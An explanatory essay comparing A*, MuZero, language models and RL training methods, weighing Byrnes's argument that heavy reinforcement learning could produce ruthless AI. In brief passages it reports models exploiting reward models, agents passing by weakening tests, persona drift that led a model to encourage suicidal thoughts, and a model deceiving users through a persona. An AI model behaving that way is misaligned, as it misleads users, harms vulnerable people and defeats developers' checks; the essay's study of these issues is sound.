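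If A* returns a bad route, there must be a fault in the map, the costs, the heuristic or the code. A bad move by MuZero could come from an error in any of its learned functions or from too short a search, and an observer can't tell which from the hidden states. Monte Carlo tree search would approach the minimax value of a two-player game if it had a perfect model and unlimited simulations, but MuZero searches with an imperfect model and a limited number of simulations.

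A* uses actual costs, but MuZero's search uses only predicted rewards. If the predictions are wrong, the search may choose an action that scores well in the model but badly in the game.

### The agent that Byrnes has in mind

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes describes brain-like AGI as more or less an actor-critic model-based RL agent. The actor is a policy that chooses actions, and the critic is a learned estimate of future reward. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it. A model-based system also learns a model of how its environment behaves and uses it to plan, whereas a model-free system learns what to do without one.

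MuZero comes much closer to this description than A* does. It learns a model, plans in it, and has both a policy and a value estimate. In a standard actor-critic system, the critic's estimates train the actor directly, whereas MuZero's policy learns to copy the results of a search guided by the value estimate. This difference matters little to Byrnes's argument, which depends on the combination of reinforcement learning and planning. MuZero is also a consequentialist in his sense, since it selects actions for their expected effects on reward.

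Byrnes uses MuZero as an existing example of a program that gets very good at something without copying people. Starting from random moves, it reached superhuman strength in Go without learning from human games. In the comments on his post, Byrnes considers whether AI systems shut in a box for thousands of years could invent new sciences, as humanity has. He thinks they would need some ground truth to learn from, which would amount to an objective. MuZero's self-play is a small version of this scenario, with the results of the games as the ground truth.

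Inventing new sciences would be a much harder training task to set up, because no program can score a new scientific theory as easily as Go software can score a finished game. Go software can score millions of games correctly with very little computation. For science, someone would have to choose a reward, and RL agents have often exploited flaws in their rewards. MuZero also stops learning when its training ends, whereas Byrnes is worried about a system that keeps learning and building on its own discoveries.

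MuZero's single-minded pursuit of reward therefore supports only part of Byrnes's case. It shows that a system can learn to plan very effectively for a reward, but not how such a system would treat people, because its games contain none. Byrnes is happy for ruthless consequentialist AIs to play chess. He believes that human brains also combine reinforcement learning with planning, and that people are not ruthless because evolution gave them social instincts. MuZero's reward includes no equivalent of those instincts, which a program doesn't need to play Go well.

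## Large language models: predicting human text, then playing an assistant

MuZero became superhuman at Go without training on human games. LLMs, by contrast, begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict human writing, including books, news stories, computer code and arguments on web forums.

### Tokens and the transformer

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. Software might split "frogfish" into "frog" and "fish". The vocabulary usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, each with its own number. The model receives only these numbers, not the individual letters, which is one reason LLMs have miscounted the R's in "strawberry".

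Almost all LLMs use a network design called the transformer. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often dozens. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into the list for the current one. In "Anna lent Tom her umbrella because he", attention can bring information about Tom to "he". The layer then processes each list separately. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's list to score every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one.

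An LLM predicts one token at a time, but the calculation behind each prediction can involve working out what comes further ahead. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of a chess game, where a model can predict the next move more easily if it works out how the game is likely to continue. The network can also reuse calculations from earlier tokens when predicting later ones, so training favours some calculations that only become useful several words later.

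### A vocabulary of four words

Suppose that a model knows only four possible next words and has to continue "She filled the kettle to make some". To turn its scores into probabilities, it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which here is 11.48. The training program then compares the prediction with the word that the human writer used:

loss = −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

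| Next word | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability | Loss if the writer used this word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| coffee | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 1.44 |
| soup | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 2.44 |
| rain | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 3.44 |

If the writer used "coffee", the loss is 1.44. The program calculates how each parameter in the network affected the loss and adjusts them all slightly to lower it. "Coffee" becomes a little more likely after this sentence and similar ones, and the program moves on to the next token.

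Over many texts, the model has the lowest average loss when its probabilities match how often people write each word. Suppose that 60% of writers put "tea" here and 40% put "coffee". A model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. One that gives 0.9 to "tea" and 0.1 to "coffee" has an average loss of 0.98, because its loss is 2.30 each time the word is "coffee".

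To write text, the software samples from the model's probabilities by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. In the table's example, a number up to 0.64 means "tea" and one between 0.64 and 0.88 means "coffee". If the number is 0.71, the software adds "coffee" to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Developers often adjust sampling with a setting called temperature. The software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "tea" rises from 64% to 86%.

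In pretraining, the next token always comes from the human text rather than being sampled from the model, so training never favours a prediction for its effect on what follows. A MuZero move, by contrast, changes the rest of the game and the reward at the end.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline for rules on internet gambling and a treaty on plant varieties. Given the same prompt, Tülu 3 405B, which was further trained as an assistant, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

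### Predictors or imitators?

In pretraining, a language model that learns to predict a token also learns to produce it. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, calls this a magical transmutation of observations into behaviour, and says that brains have nothing like it. People copy one another because they want to. Someone might take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, and lose interest if a person they despise does it too. A base model doesn't need any such desire to continue either person's writing.

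In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander compares LLMs to brains using predictive coding, a theory in which the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensation and correcting its errors. On that theory, people are next-token predictors at the same level of description as LLMs are. Byrnes agrees that brains learn by prediction, so Alexander's comparison doesn't refute him. Byrnes thinks wanting comes in when a brain chooses what to do. Even a brain that predicts a tiger's leap perfectly still has to choose whether to run.

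Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that "imitation" is the wrong word for what LLMs learn, because predicting a text can take far more intelligence than writing it. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its series of LLMs.) For example, the internet probably contains a list that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Its author only had to multiply the primes, but a model has to factor the product to predict them. Similarly, a model that predicts a scientist's paper has to work out how the experiment went, while the scientist can copy the result from her notes.

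Yudkowsky also imagines someone who makes up nonsense words and ends with "mongo". A mind that knew the speaker well enough might give "mongo" a probability of 20%, for a loss of 1.61. A model that considered it one of 100,000 equally likely words would have a loss of 11.5. The speaker needed no skill to say the word, but reducing the loss from 11.5 to 1.61 would take extraordinary insight into the speaker. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if LLMs solved it by thinking as humans do. He compares a predictor to an actress who guesses which mistakes the person she is playing will make, so her performance is full of mistakes even though she isn't error-prone herself.

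One commenter objected that Yudkowsky's title makes a claim about what the models are, but his argument is only about the task they train on. Others pointed out that a real model never gets close to the lowest possible loss. It may have learned nothing about prime factors or the speaker of "mongo", because it could lower its loss much more easily by learning grammar.

Byrnes answers that Yudkowsky is thinking of human prediction, in which a person expects something and separately decides what to do about it. An actress, for example, has a life outside her role and her own reasons for playing it. Pretraining adds no separate decision between the prediction and the output, so it gives the model no obvious place for such reasons. Byrnes accepts that LLMs don't behave just like people, because much of their training text is fiction or raw data and they can generalise from it in ways that people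 wouldn't.

Byrnes's answer weakens the comparison with an actress who has aims of her own. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's point about difficulty, since the loss can keep falling long after a model predicts as well as any person. The machinery inside an LLM can be strange. Alexander describes work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents its position in the line along a spiral in six-dimensional space and makes comparisons by rotating it. But Alexander also cites research suggesting that the brain cells that track a person's location use comparably odd geometry, and nobody infers from this that people have alien goals.

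### Training the model to answer

Developers turn a base model into an assistant during post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example conversations with good replies and train the model to predict those replies, usually with the same loss as in pretraining. The model learns to follow a question with an answer instead of more questions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using judgments of whole replies. In an example from Lambert, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one first acknowledges that this sounds stressful, then suggests a single practice run. It can be hard to write a rule for which reply is better, but people can easily say which they prefer.

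Their choices train a second network, the reward model, which gives each reply a score r. A standard formula converts the difference between two scores into a prediction about the people comparing them:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the warm reply scores 2 and the blunt one 1, the formula gives a 73% probability that a person will choose the warm one. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives a higher probability to the choices people made. The LLM then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

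The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and the LLM can learn to exploit its errors. Lambert mentions length bias, where training favours longer replies whether or not they are better. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model:

training score = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability the model being trained assigns to the whole reply, p_old is the probability the original model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the new model's replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

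Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the reward model gives a flattering reply a score of 3. The reply has 100 tokens, and training has made each of them 15% more likely. This makes the whole reply over a million times more likely, so the penalty is 1.4 and the training score falls to 1.6. The warm reply scores only 2, but if its probability has merely doubled, its penalty is only 0.07 and its training score is higher, at 1.93. Since p_old comes from a model that learned to predict human text, the penalty also keeps the assistant's replies close to what people write.

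Byrnes estimates that 99% of the explanation for an LLM's skilled output is that humans would write something similar in similar circumstances. He illustrates this with odds, which he admits are invented, of an LLM producing a difficult proof: 1 in 10^50 before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the total improvement, or about 95%. But measuring in factors of ten gives very little weight to the improvement a mathematician would care about, which is post-training's increase in the success rate from one in a thousand to almost one in three.

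The evidence on whether post-training teaches anything new is mixed. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites a study in which LLMs struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, which suggests that post-training mostly brings out existing abilities. It also cites a study in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

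### The model, the character and the product

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic distinguish the LLM from the Assistant, a character whose lines it produces. The model receives a chat as something like a script, with the user's words under one heading and a space for the reply under another. During pretraining, the model learns to continue the speech of politicians, fictional villains and web forum users. According to the persona selection model, post-training selects and refines one character from this repertoire. The company then builds a product around the model, with a chat window, filters and perhaps a memory of earlier conversations.

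A complaint about "the AI" can be about the LLM, the Assistant, or the product. If the AI gives the wrong date for a battle, the LLM may never have learned the right one. If it refuses to write a rude limerick, post-training may have made the Assistant tend to refuse such requests, or a filter in the product may have blocked this one. If it mentions something the user wrote last month, the product has probably stored it.

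A language model can stop playing the Assistant when its input lacks the usual chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without that format, it continued the text as if it were part of a code file instead of writing a poem. The Assistant also shows signs of its origins in human writing. In one test, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

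Researchers have also looked for such characters inside the network. Marks and colleagues describe 2025 work at Anthropic in which Chen and colleagues found patterns of activity, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, the habit of flattering the user. Adding one of these patterns to the network's activity produced the trait. Instructions, examples and training data could all strengthen or weaken the patterns.

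In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped how three openly available models represent 275 characters, from consultants and reviewers to ghosts and pirates. They had each model play every role with five different instructions and 240 questions, then averaged its internal activity for each role over the replies that were in character. In all three models, these averages differed most along a line from assistant-like roles to fantastical ones, and the models' normal Assistant was very close to the assistant-like end.

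Post-training doesn't seem to have created this dimension. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main dimensions in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, one of the three models, when it processed replies written by the post-trained version. The base model could therefore distinguish the characters, but the comparison didn't test how well it could play them.

Lu and colleagues also found that the Assistant could slip out of character. Requests for help with coding and other well-defined tasks kept the models near their usual position, so a user who asks only for that kind of help sees the Assistant at its most stable. Emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature moved the models away from that position. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers reduced such harmful replies, without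 making the model less capable, by limiting how far its activity could move along the axis.

Post-training changes how a model writes the user's lines as well as the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in the user's voice. In it, the user planned to flip a coin and request a dice calculation if it came up heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The message stopped after "it came up", and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

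One explanation is that the LLM has acquired preferences of its own and only wears the Assistant as a mask. People who hold this view often draw the LLM as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction. Another explanation is that the LLM is more like an operating system, with no aims of its own, and that some of the Assistant's traits have carried over into the other text it produces. Marks and colleagues think their evidence is not enough to choose between these views.

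They also describe how an LLM could deceive a user without any of its characters lying. Suppose a company trains a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might play Alice, who knows the results and pretends not to. It might instead switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the subject comes up. The user gets the same false impression either way, but a researcher who checked the characters for dishonesty would find nothing wrong with Bob.

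The persona account may fit future models less well. Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier post-training could give an LLM goals that belong to no character. The account did not seem to them to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the account for today's models but objects that human writing contains no real superintelligence to base a superintelligent Assistant on.

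### Compared with A* and MuZero

| | A* | MuZero | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the objective comes from | edge costs and a goal that someone supplies | reward from a game or other environment | human text in pretraining, human preferences in RLHF |
| What happens at each step | it expands the most promising node | it simulates possible actions and picks one | it calculates probabilities for the next token, and the software samples one |
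| When it stops | on selecting the goal, or when no nodes are left | at the end of the game | on producing a token that marks the end, or at a length limit |

An LLM has no goal state to test for. It can end a proof with "as required" whether or not the proof is correct, because people end proofs that way. It also has no built-in search. A* can replace its route to a town when it finds a shorter one, but basic sampling never removes a token once it is generated. The model can only correct a mistake by writing more text, as people do when they think aloud.

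The part of MuZero most like an LLM is its policy network, which chose YouTube's compression settings without search. The network learned its probabilities from MuZero's own searches, whereas a base model learns them from human text. RLHF makes LLMs somewhat more like MuZero by adding a reward, but that reward is based on people's opinions of the replies, and training also penalizes moving too far from the original model.

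Training on human text teaches an LLM many considerations that nobody had to write into an objective. Unlike an A* search that minimizes only driving time, a chatbot asked for directions might suggest avoiding a school at half past three, because people who give directions sometimes do. It might also invent a street, because it was trained to produce likely text and has no map.

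## Systems that combine language models, reinforcement learning and search

Developers can stop a chatbot from inventing streets by connecting it to a route planner. The LLM turns "How do I get to the station?" into a start and a destination, a search program similar to A* finds the route, and the LLM puts the result into sentences. The LLM was probably also trained with reinforcement learning, in which it wrote many answers and a program checked them. Someone who asks a phone for directions may therefore be using a system that combines search like that of A*, reinforcement learning like that of MuZero, and a base language model.

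### Rewarding answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program instead of people's opinions. The program might compare the answer to a maths problem with the correct one, or run code to see whether it passes its tests. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) made the method well known. Both models write a long chain of thought before answering, in which they can try an approach, correct a mistake and start again.

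A common form of RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The training program repeats the following steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, sampling its tokens so that the answers differ.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The program scores each answer against the rest of the group.
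4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.
5. The updated model moves on to new questions.

The score in step 3 is the answer's advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose the model is asked for the total cost of four pens at £3 each and two notebooks at £5 each, and it writes four answers. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

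| Answer | How the model got it | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| £22 | 4 × 3 + 2 × 5 | 1 | +1.73 |
| £26 | swapped the quantities | 0 | −0.58 |
| £48 | multiplied six items by £8 | 0 | −0.58 |
| £8 | added one pen and one notebook | 0 | −0.58 |

If the model later gets three of four answers right, each correct answer has an advantage of only +0.58 and the wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

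The program also limits how much a single round can change the model. It compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops rewarding changes beyond a set ratio, often 20%. If a token in the £22 answer had a probability of 0.50 before this round, the incentive to raise it disappears at about 0.60.

Every token in the £22 answer gets the same +1.73, even if half the answer was irrelevant to the sum. MuZero's training gives more specific feedback, because its search compares individual moves. *RL in Name Only* argues that the usual description of the task, which treats the model's situation as just the text so far, makes the problem so simple that it doesn't quite need RL. A token in a sum is simply added to the text, without an opponent's reply like those MuZero faces in chess.

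### From a model to an agent

An LLM with tools does meet replies from outside. A program called a harness connects the model to the tools and runs a loop:

1. The harness gives the model the user's request and a description of each tool, such as one that looks up trains.
2. The model writes either a final answer or a request to use a tool, in a format that the harness recognises.
3. If the model has asked for a tool, the harness runs it and adds the result to the text.
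4. The model continues the longer text, and the loop repeats until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit on time or money.

If a user asks for the cheapest train to York on Friday, the model might request a timetable, find that the morning trains cost £40, look up the afternoon ones, and answer that the 14:10 costs £12. It is still predicting tokens at every step, but some of those tokens now trigger actions. If the harness includes a tool for buying tickets, a badly predicted token can result in buying a £40 ticket the user didn't want.

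Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, gives the example of a base model that continues "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. He doesn't count this as a true goal, but once the model has tools, the same predictions about what people do next can produce real goal-seeking actions without reinforcement learning. For instance, if a tool controls the heating, a model trained on enough text about cold people may turn it up.

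Developers can apply RLVR to the whole loop. The model makes several attempts to fix a bug in a program, the harness runs the program's tests after each attempt, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. An early action now affects the model's later inputs, as it does in a game. The reward still depends only on what the checker measures, so an attempt that passes by weakening the tests may score as well as one that fixes the bug.

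### What RLVR adds to a base model

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes claims that LLMs get their impressive abilities almost entirely from imitation, and cites three papers from 2025 that play down the role of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). He cares how much comes from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning because he expects reinforcement learning to make models more ruthless.

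*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after RLVR by giving them many attempts at each problem. It uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will probably fail the first time but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

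Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. For example, a base model might have a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of the two problems on a test. If training raises that chance to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but pass@256 drops from 99% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems that include pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Given 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

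A model that makes hundreds of attempts might simply guess a right answer. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, with at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 out of 25. On a harder competition, the base model did so for five out of six problems and the trained model for four out of six, but these samples are too small to conclude much from.

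Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' abilities come from the base model and are limited by it. Their evidence is consistent with this for the models they tested, which had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. They leave open whether much more RLVR would eventually give a model abilities that its base model lacks. They also suggest that RL might find new strategies if models could explore better or interact with an environment over many turns, as agents do.

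*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) presents power sampling, a method that aims to get the benefits of RLVR without further training. It raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to a power, 4 in the main experiments, and samples in proportion to the result. This favours answers that were already likely under the base model.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of one token at a time. Suppose a model can begin an answer with "First", which leads to one complete answer with a probability of 40%, or with "Since", which leads to three complete answers with a probability of 20% each. At a temperature of 0.25, the model begins with "Since" 84% of the time because that word is more likely overall, whereas power sampling begins with "First" 84% of the time because the most likely complete answer starts there.

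Nobody can list every possible answer, so the program approximates. It picks a random point in a draft, keeps what comes before, has the model rewrite the rest, and then keeps either the old version or the new one according to how likely the model finds each. This is a kind of search, with the model's own probabilities as the score. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, the results were as follows:

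| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the temperature alone gives about two thirds of GRPO's improvement in mathematics, so much of what looks like new skill is just less random sampling. Power sampling gets closer to GRPO's improvement, but it generates almost nine times as many tokens. Karan and Du's most dramatic result is a less convincing comparison, because GRPO made the model in that test, Phi-3.5-mini, worse at coding. The untrained model scored 21.3%, compared with 13.4% after GRPO and 73.2% with power sampling.

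In the third paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) identified patterns of activity inside the networks that correspond to moves in reasoning, such as checking a result or going back a step. They then ran a base model and added these patterns to its activity at the moments when a trained reasoning model would have used them. This recovered up to 91% of the difference in performance between the two models without changing any parameters, and it affected only 12% of the tokens. On their account, base models can already make these moves, and RL mainly teaches them when to make each one.

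In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) later tested several of these explanations on the same model, a Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, using 120 problems from the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. RLVR had raised the model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling brought no consistent gain, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. The method may have room to improve, since *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up to Karan and Du with the same main title, reports better results from rewriting at points where the model's prediction of what comes next is uncertain rather than at random points.

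Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the answers but ran the trained model alongside it. Whenever the two models' first choices for the next token differed, the program used the trained model's choice. This happened for only about 4% of tokens, but it raised the score to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from RLVR. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and just forcing the base model to begin with that word recovered 35% of the gain.

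Simply imitating the trained model's other habits failed. The trained model wrote "Wait" about six times per answer, usually before checking something, but when the researchers made the base model write "Wait" at set points, the base model's score fell to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording that followed no obvious rule.

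The 4% figure supports Byrnes in one way, since the base model wrote almost everything. But help at a few points can still determine whether a model succeeds. The base model couldn't choose the right token at the right moment, and no fixed rule that Zhang and colleagues tried could do so in its place.

With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the mixture of the two 67.5%. The mixture's lead over the trained model probably isn't due to chance, though its lead over the base model could be. So RLVR had taught the model useful choices, and part of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may come from how the trained model samples rather than from those choices.

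### Evidence for new abilities

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, far longer than was usual. They report that it solved some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. Byrnes isn't persuaded that this shows the model learned new ways of solving problems. If a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed about once in 10^20 attempts. If training raises that to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time, although it has learned no new kind of step.

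That is a fair objection to the claim that RL invented the solutions, but it is much weaker support for the claim that RL adds little. A model that can produce every step of a solution, but gets each one right only one time in ten, will almost never complete a task with many steps.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method finds problems at the edge of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses RL to consolidate what the model has learned. The teacher introduces the new reasoning patterns, so the gains don't show that RL discovers them. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can exceed its original limits by training on a stronger model's answers (distillation).

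Byrnes has two further arguments that don't depend on these papers. The first is that RLVR provides much less information than pretraining. Marking a 5,000-token answer right or wrong provides at most one bit, while pretraining on 5,000 tokens of human text corrects the model at every token. He estimates that even if half of all training compute went to RLVR, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. One commenter objected that some bits matter far more than others, since a model's reasoning habits and goals might take little information to specify, while facts about every bakery in Norway take a lot.

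Byrnes's other argument is that chains of thought are still mostly readable. Under RLVR, their wording usually has no effect on the reward, so he would expect heavy RL to turn them into something like random tokens. A commenter replied that mathematicians also have wordless insights and then write them up in ordinary language. Byrnes accepts that readable text can hide some new ways of thinking, but doesn't think it can hide a complete transformation. He says RLVR has not changed any LLM as much as self-play changed AlphaZero.

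The experiments are good evidence that RLVR in small open models mostly selects and combines what the models learned in pretraining. They don't show that RLVR is unimportant, and Byrnes agrees that it matters a great deal in practice. He compares RL to an elephant in the room and imitation to Mount Everest, meaning that RL is much smaller than imitation but still too important to ignore.

### What companies don't disclose

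All of these papers use models that anyone can download. Byrnes warns that the papers are now outdated and may not describe the leading systems, whose developers have had more time and money to improve RLVR. Outsiders can't repeat Yue and colleagues' test on those systems because the companies don't release the base models.

Even the share of computing power that goes to RL is mostly unknown. Byrnes first wrote that he vaguely recalled hearing a figure above 50% for RLVR, then changed it to 20% after a commenter passed on an AI's guess based on public models. Neither number is evidence, but DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model (2025) gives a firmer one, a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, but it didn't publish the amounts. In 2026, RLHF Book's *Lecture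 5* still compares pretraining to a cake and RL to the cherry on top, but adds that for agents, RL may use a larger share of compute than this comparison suggests.

Spending on data doesn't clearly separate imitation from RL either. Byrnes quotes an estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per company, but it seems to combine spending on examples for the model to imitate with spending on tasks for RL. A company may also train one model to imitate the successful answers of another that learned by RL. Byrnes would count this as RL, although the training method is imitation.

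A large RL budget wouldn't show how much RL contributes, either. Another commenter argued that companies should spend on pretraining and RL until an extra dollar brings the same benefit in either. A company that had already pretrained on most of the useful text might therefore spend heavily on RL even if nearly all of its model's knowledge came from that text.

### Networks that take over the work of search

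Several systems from 2024 had already combined the techniques in other ways. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer called Searchformer on records of A* solving mazes and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Each record listed the nodes that A* opened and closed, with their costs, followed by the lowest-cost solution. Searchformer learned to write such records for new puzzles, so it searched by predicting text.

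The researchers then had the model write several search records for each puzzle and trained it on the short ones that still ended in the best solution. It found the best solution to 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles, with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A* program it had learned from. It missed the best solution in the other 6.3%, so it lacks the guarantee that makes A* valuable. It also wasn't faster than A*, even when it took fewer steps, because a neural network has to produce several tokens for each step. Reasoning models such as o1 have since made trial and correction in text common, mostly by learning from reward instead of copying A*.

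A chess program can play well without searching during the game if it learns from a program that does search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) used Stockfish, which explores possible replies before rating a move, to evaluate the moves in 10 million games. This gave them about 15 billion examples, which they used to train a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's evaluations. The transformer played the move it rated highest, without exploring replies, and reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on the website Lichess.

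A network may also learn to look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, with its tree search turned off. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could predict the network's own move two turns ahead from its internal activity with 92% accuracy. When they altered the activity for the square where that later move would land, the network's choice of first move got much worse than when they altered the activity for most other squares. The network was therefore using the future move to choose the present one, at least in the tactical positions they selected.

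Explicit search remains useful despite these results. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues improved the play of a language model trained on board games by adding search to it (*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, 2024). They report that the system plays chess at grandmaster level while considering about as many moves per decision as a human grandmaster does.

AlphaProof combines a language model with the methods of AlphaZero. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step. The language model proposes possible next steps, a tree search explores them, and a proof that Lean accepts earns a reward. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring one point below the gold medal threshold. People had to translate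 the problems into Lean by hand, and one solution took three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores from LLMs that wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. By 2026 LLMs were producing results on open research problems, including the unit distance conjecture in geometry. Byrnes thinks mathematicians can absorb these results quickly because the results fit concepts people already had. In his view, even these results build on the human mathematics in the training data rather than replace it.

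### Properties that sort these systems better than their names

The word "transformer" covers Searchformer, the chess player and ChatGPT, and "reinforcement learning" covers both MuZero's self-play and a few rounds of GRPO on school mathematics. Four properties separate the systems more usefully:

| System | Source of the objective | Model of its environment | Search during use | Range of action |
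|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | costs and a goal that people supply | supplied | until it selects the goal | routes in one graph |
| MuZero | score in a game | learned | a set number of simulations per move | moves in that game |
| DeepMind's chess transformer | Stockfish's evaluations | no separate model | none explicit | chess moves |
| AlphaProof | Lean's verdict on a proof | supplied by Lean | tree search | lines of a proof |
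| Base LLM | human text | no separate model | none built in | text |
| LLM agent after RLVR | human text, human preferences and automatic checks | no separate model, but tools report results | attempts written out as text, and any search its tools do | whatever its tools can reach |

These properties can vary independently. AlphaProof searches far more than a customer service agent, but it can only write proofs, while the agent may be able to issue refunds. The chess transformer resembles an LLM in design, but its range of action is closer to that of A*. The likely cause of a mistake also depends on the source of the objective. If AlphaProof proves the wrong theorem, someone probably translated the problem badly, whereas an LLM agent's mistake could come from the human writing it was trained on, a rater's preference or a carelessly written test.

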